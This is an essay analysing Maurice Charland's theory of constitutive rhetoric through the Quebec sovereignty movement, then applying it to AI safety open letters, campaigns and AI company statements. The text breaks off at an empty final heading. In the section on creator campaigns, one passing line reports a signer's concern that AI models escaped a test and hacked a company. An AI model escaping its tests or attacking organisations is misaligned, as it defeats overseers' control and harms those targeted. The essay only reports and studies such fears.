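# Maurice Charland's constitutive rhetoric and the making of an "AI safety" public

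## Charland's theory and the Quebec case

Constitutive rhetoric is speech or writing that gives its audience a shared identity, which can then serve as the basis for asking them to act. A speaker who opens with "fellow workers" identifies the listeners as workers before asking them to do anything. The American legal scholar James Boyd White introduced the term in 1985. The best-known version of the idea comes from Maurice Charland's *Constitutive Rhetoric* (1987), an essay on the independence movement in Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province. Charland had already written a dissertation on the subject, *Discourse and Power* (1983).

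Other scholars have since applied the theory beyond Quebec. It also seems to suit much writing about artificial intelligence, whose authors often speak for an undefined "we". Two examples are the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and "We Will Not Be Divided", a statement by employees of AI companies. AI safety is work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI, often with an emphasis on catastrophe and loss of control. It has researchers and organisations, but it is much less clear whether it has a public, meaning people joined by attending to the same address and not by prior membership.

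### Where does an audience come from?

Students of rhetoric usually ask whether a speaker will persuade an audience, and they assume that the audience already has its interests and prejudices and is free to judge. Charland thinks this leaves out how the audience got its identity. It is an old observation that praising Athens is easier in front of Athenians than in front of Spartans, but that doesn't explain how people in Athens came to think of themselves as Athenians. Persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because an appeal to Athenian pride works only on people who already identify as Athenians.

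Charland borrows from four writers to build his theory. In 1951 the American critic Kenneth Burke proposed that the key term for a "new" rhetoric should be identification, where that of the "old" had been persuasion. He meant coming to see oneself as one with others through shared language, often without noticing. In 1970 the American rhetorician Edwin Black described the "second persona", the reader whom a text implies and who may differ a good deal from its actual readers. Black's example was the phrase "the cancer of communism", from which a critic can guess the politics of the listener it suits. Taken together, the two ideas suggest, roughly, that real readers identify with the implied one. Charland accepts this account but finds it incomplete, because it doesn't explain what those readers were beforehand or what sort of thing they are identifying with.

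Charland takes the concept of interpellation from the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who used the word for the experience of being hailed as a certain kind of person and answering to it. In the standard illustration, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and whoever turns round has accepted being the "you". Charland applies this to rhetoric. In his account, interpellation happens before any argument, as soon as someone recognises that a text is addressing them, because acknowledging the address means accepting the description of oneself that comes with it. Unlike the policeman's single shout, this hailing usually goes on for years, as part of how a society brings people up.

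Charland takes from the rhetorician Michael McGee the idea that "the people" is a fiction that becomes real when individuals live by it. McGee noted in 1975 that even those who address "the people" disagree about its character. Charland goes further and argues that a new description of a people can also change who belongs to it.

Charland's answer to the puzzle is roughly that a text addresses readers as though they already formed a group, and those who respond become the group by responding. For this to work, the group's existence must look like a plain fact. The ideological "trick", as Charland calls it, is that the people, the most rhetorical thing in the text, appears to lie outside rhetoric.

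### From "Canadiens français" to "Québécois"

In 1967 a new political group, the Mouvement Souveraineté-Association, declared "Nous sommes des Québécois" ("We are Québécois") and called for Quebec's independence. Until then French speakers in the province had usually called themselves "Canadiens français" (French Canadians). Charland treats the declaration as the moment when a new political subject entered Quebec's public life, one whose existence could justify a new state. Within a decade even some supporters of the Canadian federation were using the word "Québécois".

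The movement's successor, the Parti Québécois, won the provincial election of November 1976. In 1979 its government published a White Paper proposing "sovereignty-association", meaning political independence with continued economic ties to Canada, and it called a referendum for May 1980 on a mandate to negotiate this. The White Paper contained ordinary arguments about why Quebec would be better off, but it made them as part of a history that presented the Québécois of 1980 as the same people who had explored New France, suffered under the British conquest and struggled to build a provincial state.

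Charland examines a passage about the 1830s, when the elected parliament of Lower Canada (now Quebec) worked in French and a British governor kept vetoing its measures. The representatives drew up their demands, and the governor dissolved the house. The Patriote party then won 77 of the 88 seats and repeated the demands, and the house was dissolved again. In Charland's reading, the story sets a democratic victory against brute power to show readers that being French is incompatible with being a loyal subject of the larger state. It also presents Quebec's own parliament as the proper place for the fight.

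Unlike a classical narrative, the history leaves its plot unresolved. The people has not yet won its independence, and only the voters of 1980 can complete the story.

The No side won the 1980 referendum by almost twenty points, and fewer than half of French-speaking voters chose sovereignty. Charland still considers the constitutive rhetoric powerful, citing the election of the Parti Québécois and the strength of the sovereignty vote. He reasons that a large share of the population voted on the basis of an identity that had barely existed in mainstream politics thirteen years earlier. This is a fair point about the identity, but it is less persuasive about the story as a whole, which was supposed to make sovereignty feel natural for a Québécois to want.

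### How the story binds its readers

Charland finds three "ideological effects" in narratives of this kind. One is the collective subject, a group treated as a single actor that suffers, wants and decides. Telling "the story of the Québécois" already asserts that such a character exists. It also gives people a shared identity that transcends their quarrels, so a factory worker and a factory owner can both be Québécois. Charland admits that a strict empiricist could object that societies have no souls or struggles and that only individuals act. The reply is that individuals do act in concert, and that it can be reasonable to describe their combined actions as the act of a group.

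The second effect is the transhistorical subject, a collective said to be the same across generations, living and dead. In Quebec, ancestry supplied the link. People born around 1950 were said to have a right to a state because "members of their community" had claimed and settled the land some three centuries before. Historians have noticed something similar without using rhetorical theory. *Mythistoires de Losers*, a study of how Quebecers of French-Canadian descent tell their past, starts from the hypothesis that a human group exists insofar as it becomes the subject of its own history.

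The remaining effect is the illusion of freedom. Characters in a story seem to choose, but the author has fixed the ending. Readers who identify with a people that has struggled for self-determination since the Conquest can't vote to remain a minority without contradicting that story. Charland claims that they feel free even though only one choice is consistent with it. Later scholars sometimes describe the effect differently. Bishop (2025), in *TERF by Any Other Name*, calls it an illusion of freedom from previous identities, the feeling of having escaped an old self. That may well happen too, but this description leaves out the fixed ending, which connects the story to the vote.

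A disinterested reader could notice all three effects without being moved by them. Charland says the rhetoric has political force only if two more things happen. Readers must accept that they are the people being addressed, which does not happen with every text, and the story must require a real-world act through which they confirm who they are. In Quebec, this meant coming to think of oneself as Québécois and then voting Yes because that is what a Québécois does.

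New identities of this sort are mostly old ones reworked. A person holds several identities at once, and a writer can make use of the conflicts between them. "Canadien français" was an awkward basis for a state because some French Canadians lived in Ontario or New Brunswick and some Quebec residents spoke English. The White Paper repeatedly described French Canadians as a powerless minority with no homeland. It then combined this ethnic identity with another that most of its readers held, that of a Quebec resident with a vote and a provincial government, to form "Québécois." The new identity removed the discomfort of being a minority in Canada by having people count themselves within Quebec, where French speakers were the majority.

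### Who gets left out

William Shaw and Lionel Albert, two Quebec opponents of sovereignty, called the name "Québécois" a "semantic fraud" in their 1980 book *Partition*. They argued that there was no Québécois people, that the word properly meant residents of Quebec City, and that separatists were using it to insinuate that French Canadians in Ontario and New Brunswick were a different people. Charland replies that the French-Canadian nation they defend is just as much a product of rhetoric. This seems right as far as it goes, and it rules out the idea that one name is natural and the other fake. But if every people is a fiction until somebody lives it, the theory gives us no way to call a particular "we" dishonest, and Shaw and Albert's complaint about the French Canadians outside Quebec still needs an answer.

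Quebec held a second referendum on sovereignty in 1995, and the No side won by just over one percentage point. Bruner (1997), in *From Ethnic Nationalism to Strategic Multiculturalism*, studied what Premier Jacques Parizeau said that night. Bruner draws on Benedict Anderson's idea of nations as "imagined communities" rather than on Charland, but studies the same people fifteen years later. About 60 percent of French speakers had voted Yes, while about 95 percent of those whose first language was not French had voted No. Parizeau told the crowd, "Let's talk about us. Sixty per cent of us voted in favor", and blamed the defeat on money and "the ethnic vote". His arithmetic was more or less correct, and newspapers had printed similar figures. The reaction was so hostile, including among separatists, that Parizeau had to resign within days.

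Bruner's explanation is that the identity the premier relied on had been changing. Earlier nationalists had spoken of the "pure laine" (pure wool) Québécois, descended from the settlers of New France. By 1995 the movement needed votes from people without that ancestry. Lucien Bouchard, its most popular leader, had corrected a radio host who used "Québecer" to mean only French speakers, though that same month he had also complained that "white races" in Quebec were having too few children. After succeeding Parizeau, Bouchard gave speeches describing a nationalism that included all Quebecers. Bruner leaves open whether this shift was sincere or tactical, and notes that many of Parizeau's critics seemed to object more to the bad image he created than to what he said.

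The Parizeau affair reveals a difficulty that is easy to miss in Charland's essay. The conquest and the lost battles gave secession its motive, but an immigrant from Haiti or an English-speaking Montrealer cannot easily take that past as their own. If the "we" is widened to include them, the motive weakens. Bruner asks why a multicultural Quebec, which already had the power to protect its language, would still need to secede from a multicultural Canada. The affair also suggests that audiences have more say than the word "interpellated" implies, since they rejected a version of themselves offered by their own leader.

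A group's boundary often separates it from an enemy. In 1983 George Cheney, a scholar of organisational communication, used Burke's phrase "identification by antithesis" for unity built on a common foe. He separately described the "assumed we", a pronoun that includes people in a group without any argument. Goehring and Dionisopoulos (2013) applied identification by antithesis to *The Turner Diaries*, an American white-supremacist novel, which they read as constitutive rhetoric. Josefine Berring, in a Danish student thesis, adds negative identification to Charland's list as a fourth ideological effect. The addition may not be strictly necessary, since Charland already has Canada as the antagonist in the people's drama, but it is a useful reminder to look for an antagonist in other cases.

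### Signing for a people that does not exist yet

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida found a related problem in the United States Declaration of Independence. Its signers claimed to represent "the people", but the people did not exist as a body that could have representatives until they signed. The signature therefore depended on an authority that it created.

The history supports this. Belanger (2016), in *Rhetoric and Collective Necessity*, points out that in 1776 "no such thing as an American existed". Few public officials had argued openly for self-government before that year. Loyalists made up about a quarter of the colonial population throughout the war, and some 75,000 of them fled at its end. Yet the Declaration opens with "one people" dissolving its ties to another, as though only the reasons remained to be explained. Belanger describes the Declaration as a narrative of "resigned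 inevitability", in which the revolutionaries have no choice. This is close to Charland's illusion of freedom, except that here the revolutionaries themselves say they are constrained and present the constraint as a virtue.

The paradox is less damaging than it sounds, because the signers' authority can come after the signing. Belanger reports the historian Garry Wills's view that the Declaration created thirteen countries with little in common, and that Americans of the following century read a single nation back into it. If Wills is right, the people for whom the signers spoke formed decades later, among the document's later readers. On the day of signing, nobody could have told from the document alone whether its "one people" was real.

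### Telling success from failure

Uptake occurs when real people adopt the identity a text offers and act on it. Charland has some evidence of it in the spread of the word "Québécois," an election and a referendum, but these facts don't show that the texts were responsible. Bruner describes how the provincial government had been enlarging its departments of education and culture since the 1960s, and in 1977 introduced Bill 101, which required municipalities, school boards and local health services to draw up their official texts in French only. Measures like these might have made people feel Québécois without their reading a manifesto. Charland could answer that schools and laws hail people too, but then the theory would cover most of culture, and it would be hard to say what would count against it.

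The federalist who says "I am Québécois" and votes No is a harder case. This voter has accepted the identity in the White Paper but not the Yes vote that is supposed to follow from it. Charland can explain this, since people live within several conflicting stories at once. But the theory then fits either result, because a Yes can be attributed to the White Paper's story and a No to some other one. The theory can describe how a text invites people into an identity, but establishing that they accepted it requires outside evidence.

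Bishop offers something closer to a test. The essay is about "gender-critical" feminists, whose opponents call them trans-exclusionary, and Bishop writes as an opponent. Bishop argues that they formed a lasting collective identity, which the white lesbian separatists of feminism's second wave, whom Karen Tate studied in 2005, could not. On this account, the new label worked because it eased contradictions in its adopters' existing beliefs and let them regard a position that others called hateful as feminist. That suggests a general rule that an identity catches on when it relieves a strain in the ones people already have, and the rule fits "Québécois" rather well. But Bishop's evidence consists of books such as Janice Raymond's *The Transsexual Empire* and Holly Lawford-Smith's *Gender-Critical Feminism*, along with a blog, campaign organisations and social media posts. These show that the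 identity has adherents, but not how many it has or that relief from contradiction drew them.

Gorman (2023), in *From Textual Subjects to Voracious Feminists*, studied an actual audience of 34 students in a 2020 university course on rhetoric, women, gender and sexuality. More than half had enrolled to meet a general requirement. Using term papers and class transcripts, Gorman argues that some moved from vague sympathy towards feminist allyship, and that emotion, dialogue and listening mattered along with the readings. The evidence is modest because the students were writing for their own teacher and there was no comparison group. Gorman also criticizes Charland's model for relying on logic and linear causation, which seems only partly fair, since Charland says that interpellation is not persuasion in the usual sense. The point about dialogue is stronger, because the reader in Charland's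 essay responds to a call but never speaks in return.

Such challenges have been rather rare. *Constitutive Rhetoric Reexamined*, a University of Alabama thesis on Scottish nationalism, calls the theory widely influential and largely unchallenged, but argues that it has "crucial flaws" and needs a more dynamic picture of society.

### Four questions for any text

Rhetoric scholars have begun to write about AI, though mostly without using Charland's theory. In 2024, Zoltan Majdik and S. Scott Graham introduced a collection on the rhetoric of AI and on doing rhetoric with it, and Fenwick McKelvey and colleagues wrote about the publics of generative AI. No published study appears to apply Charland by name to AI safety texts. The nearest work uses discourse analysis or examines the futures that people imagine. For now, anything Charland's theory suggests about AI safety texts is an interpretation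 and needs separate evidence about readers.

Four questions carry the theory over to a new text:

- Who is "we"? The pronoun may cover the signers, the readers or everybody alive, and authors often slide between these. It also matters who stands outside, and whether there is an enemy.
- What past does the text give this "we"? Quebec had two centuries of grievance to draw on. A newer group may have to borrow its ancestors.
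- What act completes the story? In 1980 it was a vote. An act that costs nothing is easier to get, and tells you less about the person who performs it.
- Who takes it up? The text can't answer this one. The evidence has to come from people who use the name for themselves, act on it at some cost, or care enough to fight over what it means.

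## Open letters that speak for humanity

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of less than two pages. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wanted the labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. If the labs would not stop voluntarily, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk.

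### The pause letter's "we"

The meaning of "we" shifts throughout "Pause Giant AI Experiments". In "We call on all AI labs" it means the people signing. A few lines later "we must ask ourselves" whether to automate away all the jobs, and "we" now seems to mean everybody. The oddest case is the question of whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Here "we" covers both the people at a handful of companies who might develop such minds and the whole species that the minds might replace. By the end "we" have succeeded in creating powerful AI and can enjoy the rewards, though most readers had no part in creating it. The "we" who have prepared some FAQs are the staff of the Future of Life Institute.

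Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signers learned of the text only when the institute asked them to sign. Writing "we" on behalf of people who have not yet signed is a milder version of Derrida's paradox about signing for a people that does not exist yet. The "we" in "We call on" includes only those who chose to sign, while "our civilization" includes everyone, whether or not they agree with the letter.

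Most of the letter's questions have only one acceptable answer. Hardly anyone will say we should risk losing control of our civilization, so a reader who accepts being one of "us" has more or less agreed with the letter by the end of the paragraph. The illusion of freedom that Charland describes works similarly, but across a whole national history.

The letter contains little history. It claims that "society has hit pause on other technologies", and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous). These are odd precedents. Few people would call the rejection of eugenics a pause, and the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function work but resumed it three years later. The FAQs cite a better precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain experiments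 on recombinant DNA worked out rules for continuing them. But at Asilomar a small profession was restraining itself, and humanity as a whole had little to do with it.

Like the Quebec White Paper, the letter leaves its story unfinished. Either "we" enjoy a long AI summer or "we" rush unprepared into a fall. The two texts differ in who can decide the ending. Any adult Quebecer could vote Yes in 1980, but only the companies training the largest models, which the institute itself described as "a very small pool of actors", could pause in 2023. The letter addressed ordinary readers as part of humanity, but they could do little more than sign it. The companies did not pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) later noted.

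### Twenty-two words and no "we"

Two months later another American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has no "we", history, villain or deadline, and it doesn't specify whose priority this should be.

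Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had practical reasons for keeping the statement to one sentence. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he told the *New York Times* that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that he also told *Fortune* that with a longer text "people might object to small details". OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, signed the new statement, which did not call for a pause. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted the executives because it made their technology sound powerful and left them free to do as they liked.

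According to its preamble, the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge is what everybody knows and also knows that everybody else knows. Connor Leahy, a signer who ran the AI company Conjecture, described the result in the same terms in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. On this view, the worried experts already existed and only needed to find out about each other. Charland would probably be suspicious, since he thinks a text brings a group into being by treating it as already there. But the organisers' version looks correct for some signers. Hinton was already worried. He had left Google only weeks before the statement, and Meyer reports that he had held back from criticising any company while working there.

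### Asking humanity

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, uses "we" again. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that its development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition treats the public as separate from the signers and gives it a kind of veto, but the statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure public consent.

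The institute released a poll of Americans on the same day. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch announcement with a later date, reports that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone who did not pick the status quo, including any who were undecided. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, complained that no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did", although the poll covered only a sample of Americans. It is decent evidence that the idea is popular in the United States, but not evidence of what the other 96 percent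 or so of humanity thinks.

The signers were a mixed group that included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The announcement lists only people who agreed, so it doesn't show who else the institute invited. The signers also described the act in different ways. Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt seemed to be thinking mostly of chatbots that groom children and feeds full of AI-generated junk.

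Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The latest total is less clear. One copy of the institute's statement page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a 2026 listing by the institute gives 134,015. The lower figure may simply be older.

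### What the signers thought

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, offering a half-hour interview or a short form, and got 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 signers. The respondents ranged from retired academics to company heads and lived on five continents.

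Almost none of the signers in Struckman and Kupiec's study had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic view in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that you sign if on average it is close to what you believe. Struckman and Kupiec treat his view as the consensus.

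The respondents signed mostly to draw attention to their concerns. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted regulators to act, and was angry about the low pay and trauma of the content moderators whom platforms hire in poorer countries. Others worried about phishing, propaganda, unemployment or a few firms becoming more powerful than states. James Koppel, who feared extinction most, said the aim was to get as many people as possible behind "some common ground". The respondents all agreed that AI development was going too fast and should not be left entirely to the market.

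Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that this was a course paper with a small sample of people who chose to reply. Many of the earliest signers were experts whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, so they may differ a good deal from the thousands who signed later. (The total is also unclear. The students give over 50,000 within two months, but the institute displayed 27,565 in early May 2023, and its *FLI Open Letters* later gave 31,810.) Still, the paper shows that people can sign a letter to support it without accepting the identity in the text. The letter implies a reader who fears for the future of civilization, which is Black's second persona, but the actual reader was often a professor with a complaint about the software industry.

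An identity may still have formed, because Charland never required people to agree on their reasons. Testing his theory would require asking the signers what they called themselves before and after signing, and whether signing changed anything else they did. Struckman and Kupiec asked mainly about motives and opinions. If anything, their interviewees come across as members of a profession who wanted it to behave better, an identity that long predates the letter.

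### Does the criticism work?

In *Talking Existential Risk into Being* (2024), Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen judge the extinction argument by the standards of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that people who make a serious assertion implicitly claim that it is true, that shared norms justify making it, and that they mean it. The three researchers find that the argument falls short on all three claims, and worry that it steers AI towards the economic interests of a few.

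Their case about truth has weakened since 2024. It included doubt about whether machines that surpass people are a serious prospect, but by July 2026 over a thousand employees of AI companies were warning in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's control. Their warning doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes the prospect of such machines harder to dismiss.

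The charge of insincerity is stronger, at least against executives. In a tweet that the Columbia Journalism Review quotes, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft and biased systems. That's a reasonable suspicion about people who warn of extinction and then go back to working on AI. It fits Winfield and Vardi badly, since neither was selling a large model. But on a strict reading of Habermas, Vardi has a sincerity problem too, because he signed a text while disagreeing with almost every line.

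Critics often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Many of the interviewees signed because of present harms, which somewhat weakens the objection. But newspaper readers saw the letter and a few famous names, not the interviewees' reasons for signing.

Bareis and Ackerl trace the catastrophe narrative into policy, and one of their cases is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In her State of the Union speech of September 2023, she quoted the 22-word statement and then argued that Europe should lead the way on a global framework for AI. The statement has no "we", which presumably made it easy to borrow, because she could make Europe the "we". Her speech is good evidence that the warning spread, but we can learn little from it about whether any listener came to feel part of an endangered humanity.

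Groups other than those worried about extinction also offer visions of the future. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare manifesto-like texts from three camps: those who warn of existential risk, accelerationists who want to unleash AI, and critical scholars who emphasise harms rooted in existing inequality. They look at the future each camp wants, what it thinks is wrong with the present, how it views technology and how much control it thinks people have. They argue that such stories can narrow the options policymakers consider, and they want less dogma and more pragmatism. The comparison is useful for applying Charland's theory because it shows that a reader is offered several collectives to belong to, much as a Quebecer in 1980 could be Québécois, Canadian or both.

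Charland's theory explains how a text creates its "we". It can't settle whether AI could kill everyone, as the letters warn, because that depends on facts about AI. Campaigners in the 1980s also spoke for humanity when they called for a ban on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A rhetorician could have explained how they created their audience, but this would not have shown whether they were right about the chemicals.

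### Who is outside humanity?

A group usually has outsiders, but "humanity" seems to have none. The pause letter has at least two possible outsiders. One is the "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and the other is the "unelected tech leaders" to whom society must not delegate such decisions, although several technology executives signed the letter. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute is more sympathetic to the labs, suggesting that they would like a pause but feel competitive pressure to continue. Some of the interviewees thought so too. In this account, the opponent is competition between the labs, and no one in particular is to blame.

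The 22-word statement groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which threaten everyone, so executives can count themselves among the potential victims. This benefits them, but it may also be true.

Later campaigns have mostly targeted the companies. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) sets "we the people" against billionaires and names Musk and Altman. Musk was one of the most famous signers of the pause letter, so in three years he has gone from speaking for humanity to being cast as a threat to it. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, prompted by Anthropic's public offering, singles out that firm and accuses it of using a reputation for safety to amass power. Its signers include Nate Soares, who wants to halt superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who helped start the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. They want opposite things from AI but joined against a common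 opponent, which makes the statement a nearly pure case of identification by antithesis.

The 2026 campaigns have also begun to name the people they address. Ekō was collecting signatures for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, announced that it set out the goals of an "emerging pro-human movement". That name is much closer to "Québécois" than anything in the 2023 letters. Ekō concedes that many people call themselves simply "anti-AI", then offers them a "better path" on which controllable AI tools help people. "Anti-AI" is an awkward label for someone who uses a chatbot at work, and "pro-human" removes that awkwardness. If identities catch on by relieving a strain in older ones,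 as Bishop's study of gender-critical feminists suggested, this one could catch on too. But almost nobody thinks of themselves as anti-human, so people may accept the name without committing to anything.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign that YouTube creators fronted in autumn 2026, has the most complete narrative of these letters. Its sign-up form comes with the greeting "Welcome to Team Human", a friendlier version of the policeman's hail in Althusser's account of how people become subjects. The campaign then gives this "we" a history: "We limited nuclear weapons", "We saved the ozone layer", "We eradicated smallpox". Smallpox was gone by 1980, before many of the creators' viewers were born, so the "we" is a transhistorical subject like the one Charland found in Quebec. It is also a better past than the pause letter's, because people are proud of these successes. The campaign is less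 consistent about who stands outside the "we". It describes a "handful of companies" racing with no oversight, but further down the page the heads of the four leading companies call for a slowdown themselves.

### Beyond signing

The creators' reasons for signing vary as much as the professors' did. One signed to protect the environment, another to fight misinformation, and a third because of a report that AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company. The campaign advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, but subscribing to a channel about science experiments doesn't make someone a member of the campaign.

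Repeated signing is slightly better evidence. Bengio signed the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, then joined Hinton and some 400 other scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulation*). Warning about AI has clearly become part of the public identity of a small core of scientists. But it is doubtful that the letters gave Bengio and Hinton this identity, since the letters relied partly on their authority.

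In July 2026 people marched over AI in San Francisco. Marching takes more effort than signing a letter, since it takes up part of a day and means appearing in public with others who hold the same placards. That is closer to the kind of act Charland had in mind. But it is hard to tell from a march alone how the marchers see themselves, because an illustrator who has lost work and a programmer who expects extinction can join the same one. Interviews with them before and after the march would be better evidence than another hundred thousand signatures.

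A Resistbot petition with 133 signers shows, on a very small scale, what uptake might look like. Resistbot is a service for sending petitions to American officials, and *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development* was written there by someone who is "not an AI expert". The petition cites Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explains that "everyone" means "you and me, Democrats and Republicans, all of us". Here a reader adopts the collective subject and passes it on unprompted. The petition also wrongly places Sam Altman at Anthropic and calls the president a dumbass. The writer calls the role "duty-of-care advocate", a term that appears in none of the campaigns' own texts.

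## Statements by AI companies and their employees

AI companies claimed to act for humanity well before the open letters of 2023. According to its 2018 charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also writes in the charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

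A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in someone else's interest, and that person can normally go to court if the fiduciary fails. Humanity has no obvious way to take OpenAI to court. In the charter, "we" always means OpenAI, and humanity only receives the benefits, whereas the Quebec White Paper at least gave its people a vote. If the charter gives anyone an identity, it is probably the staff, who can see their well-paid jobs as service to humanity.

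OpenAI's charter contains one commitment that could work against the company's interests. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI would presumably decide which projects fit that description.

### The chief executives' essays

In autumn 2024 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay about the future on a personal website. Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" is about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is about ten times longer. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares them by close reading, paying attention to what each leaves out. Its title refers to "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology would make possible.

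Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict doubled lifespans and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, and nobody in particular seems to have decided to build it.
- The author admits that there are risks, but the admission changes nothing in the rest of the essay.
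- The future on offer can't arrive without companies like the author's, although the essay hardly mentions them.

The pronoun "we" helps create the public that these essays address. Altman writes that after thousands of years of progress "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. This "we" includes everyone who has ever lived, which is about as large as a transhistorical subject, in Charland's sense, can be. Barkett observes that "we" shifts between humanity and the firm in both essays. The "we" in the pause letter shifted in much the same way, but it made readers feel threatened by AI instead of giving them a share of the credit, as the essays do.

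Barkett's reading is convincing for Amodei but less so for Altman. The only disclaimer Barkett finds in Altman's essay is a concession that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story". That admits a risk but has nothing to do with prophets, so Altman's essay seems to contain at most three of the moves. Barkett also argues that two rivals with good reasons to sound different would not have converged unless their position in the industry pushed them to. That may be right, but the comparison includes no essay by an optimist without a company, so optimism alone could be the cause.

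Barkett's method shows what the essays do with language, but it can't establish whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret them. Barkett therefore treats the essays as attempts to establish a vision and leaves open whether they succeeded.

Barkett argues that such essays shut out other futures, including one where AI develops at a different pace, by never mentioning them. That claim looks weaker since July 2026, when Amodei signed a public request for the means to change the pace. He had published his own essay less than two years earlier, and it apparently did not stop him from considering a different pace.

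### What companies mean by "safety"

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied more ordinary company documents. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results for each company. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were mostly blog-style updates and opinion pieces.

De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety widely. In the companies' view, governments should set rules, civil society should give guidance, and users should report problems and avoid trusting a model more than it deserves. The companies are much vaguer about who would answer for an actual harm. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google warned that the wrong liability rules might "even reduce safety". De and colleagues argue that the companies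 gain authority from all this, because they come across as indispensable stewards of AI safety when they stress their technical expertise, ethical commitments and expert committees.

De and colleagues don't use Charland, but his theory suggests that these documents also offer the reader an identity as a responsible user, who has duties but no say in what the company builds.

The companies deserve some of their authority, since they know more about their models than anyone else. The argument is also hard to disprove with anything a company publishes, because resisting regulation can be read as protecting its freedom and asking for regulation can be read as posing as a good steward. The complaint about accountability is stronger. Anthropic compares its safety tests with those for nuclear power stations and aircraft, but in both industries an outside regulator can stop operations.

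### "We Will Not Be Divided"

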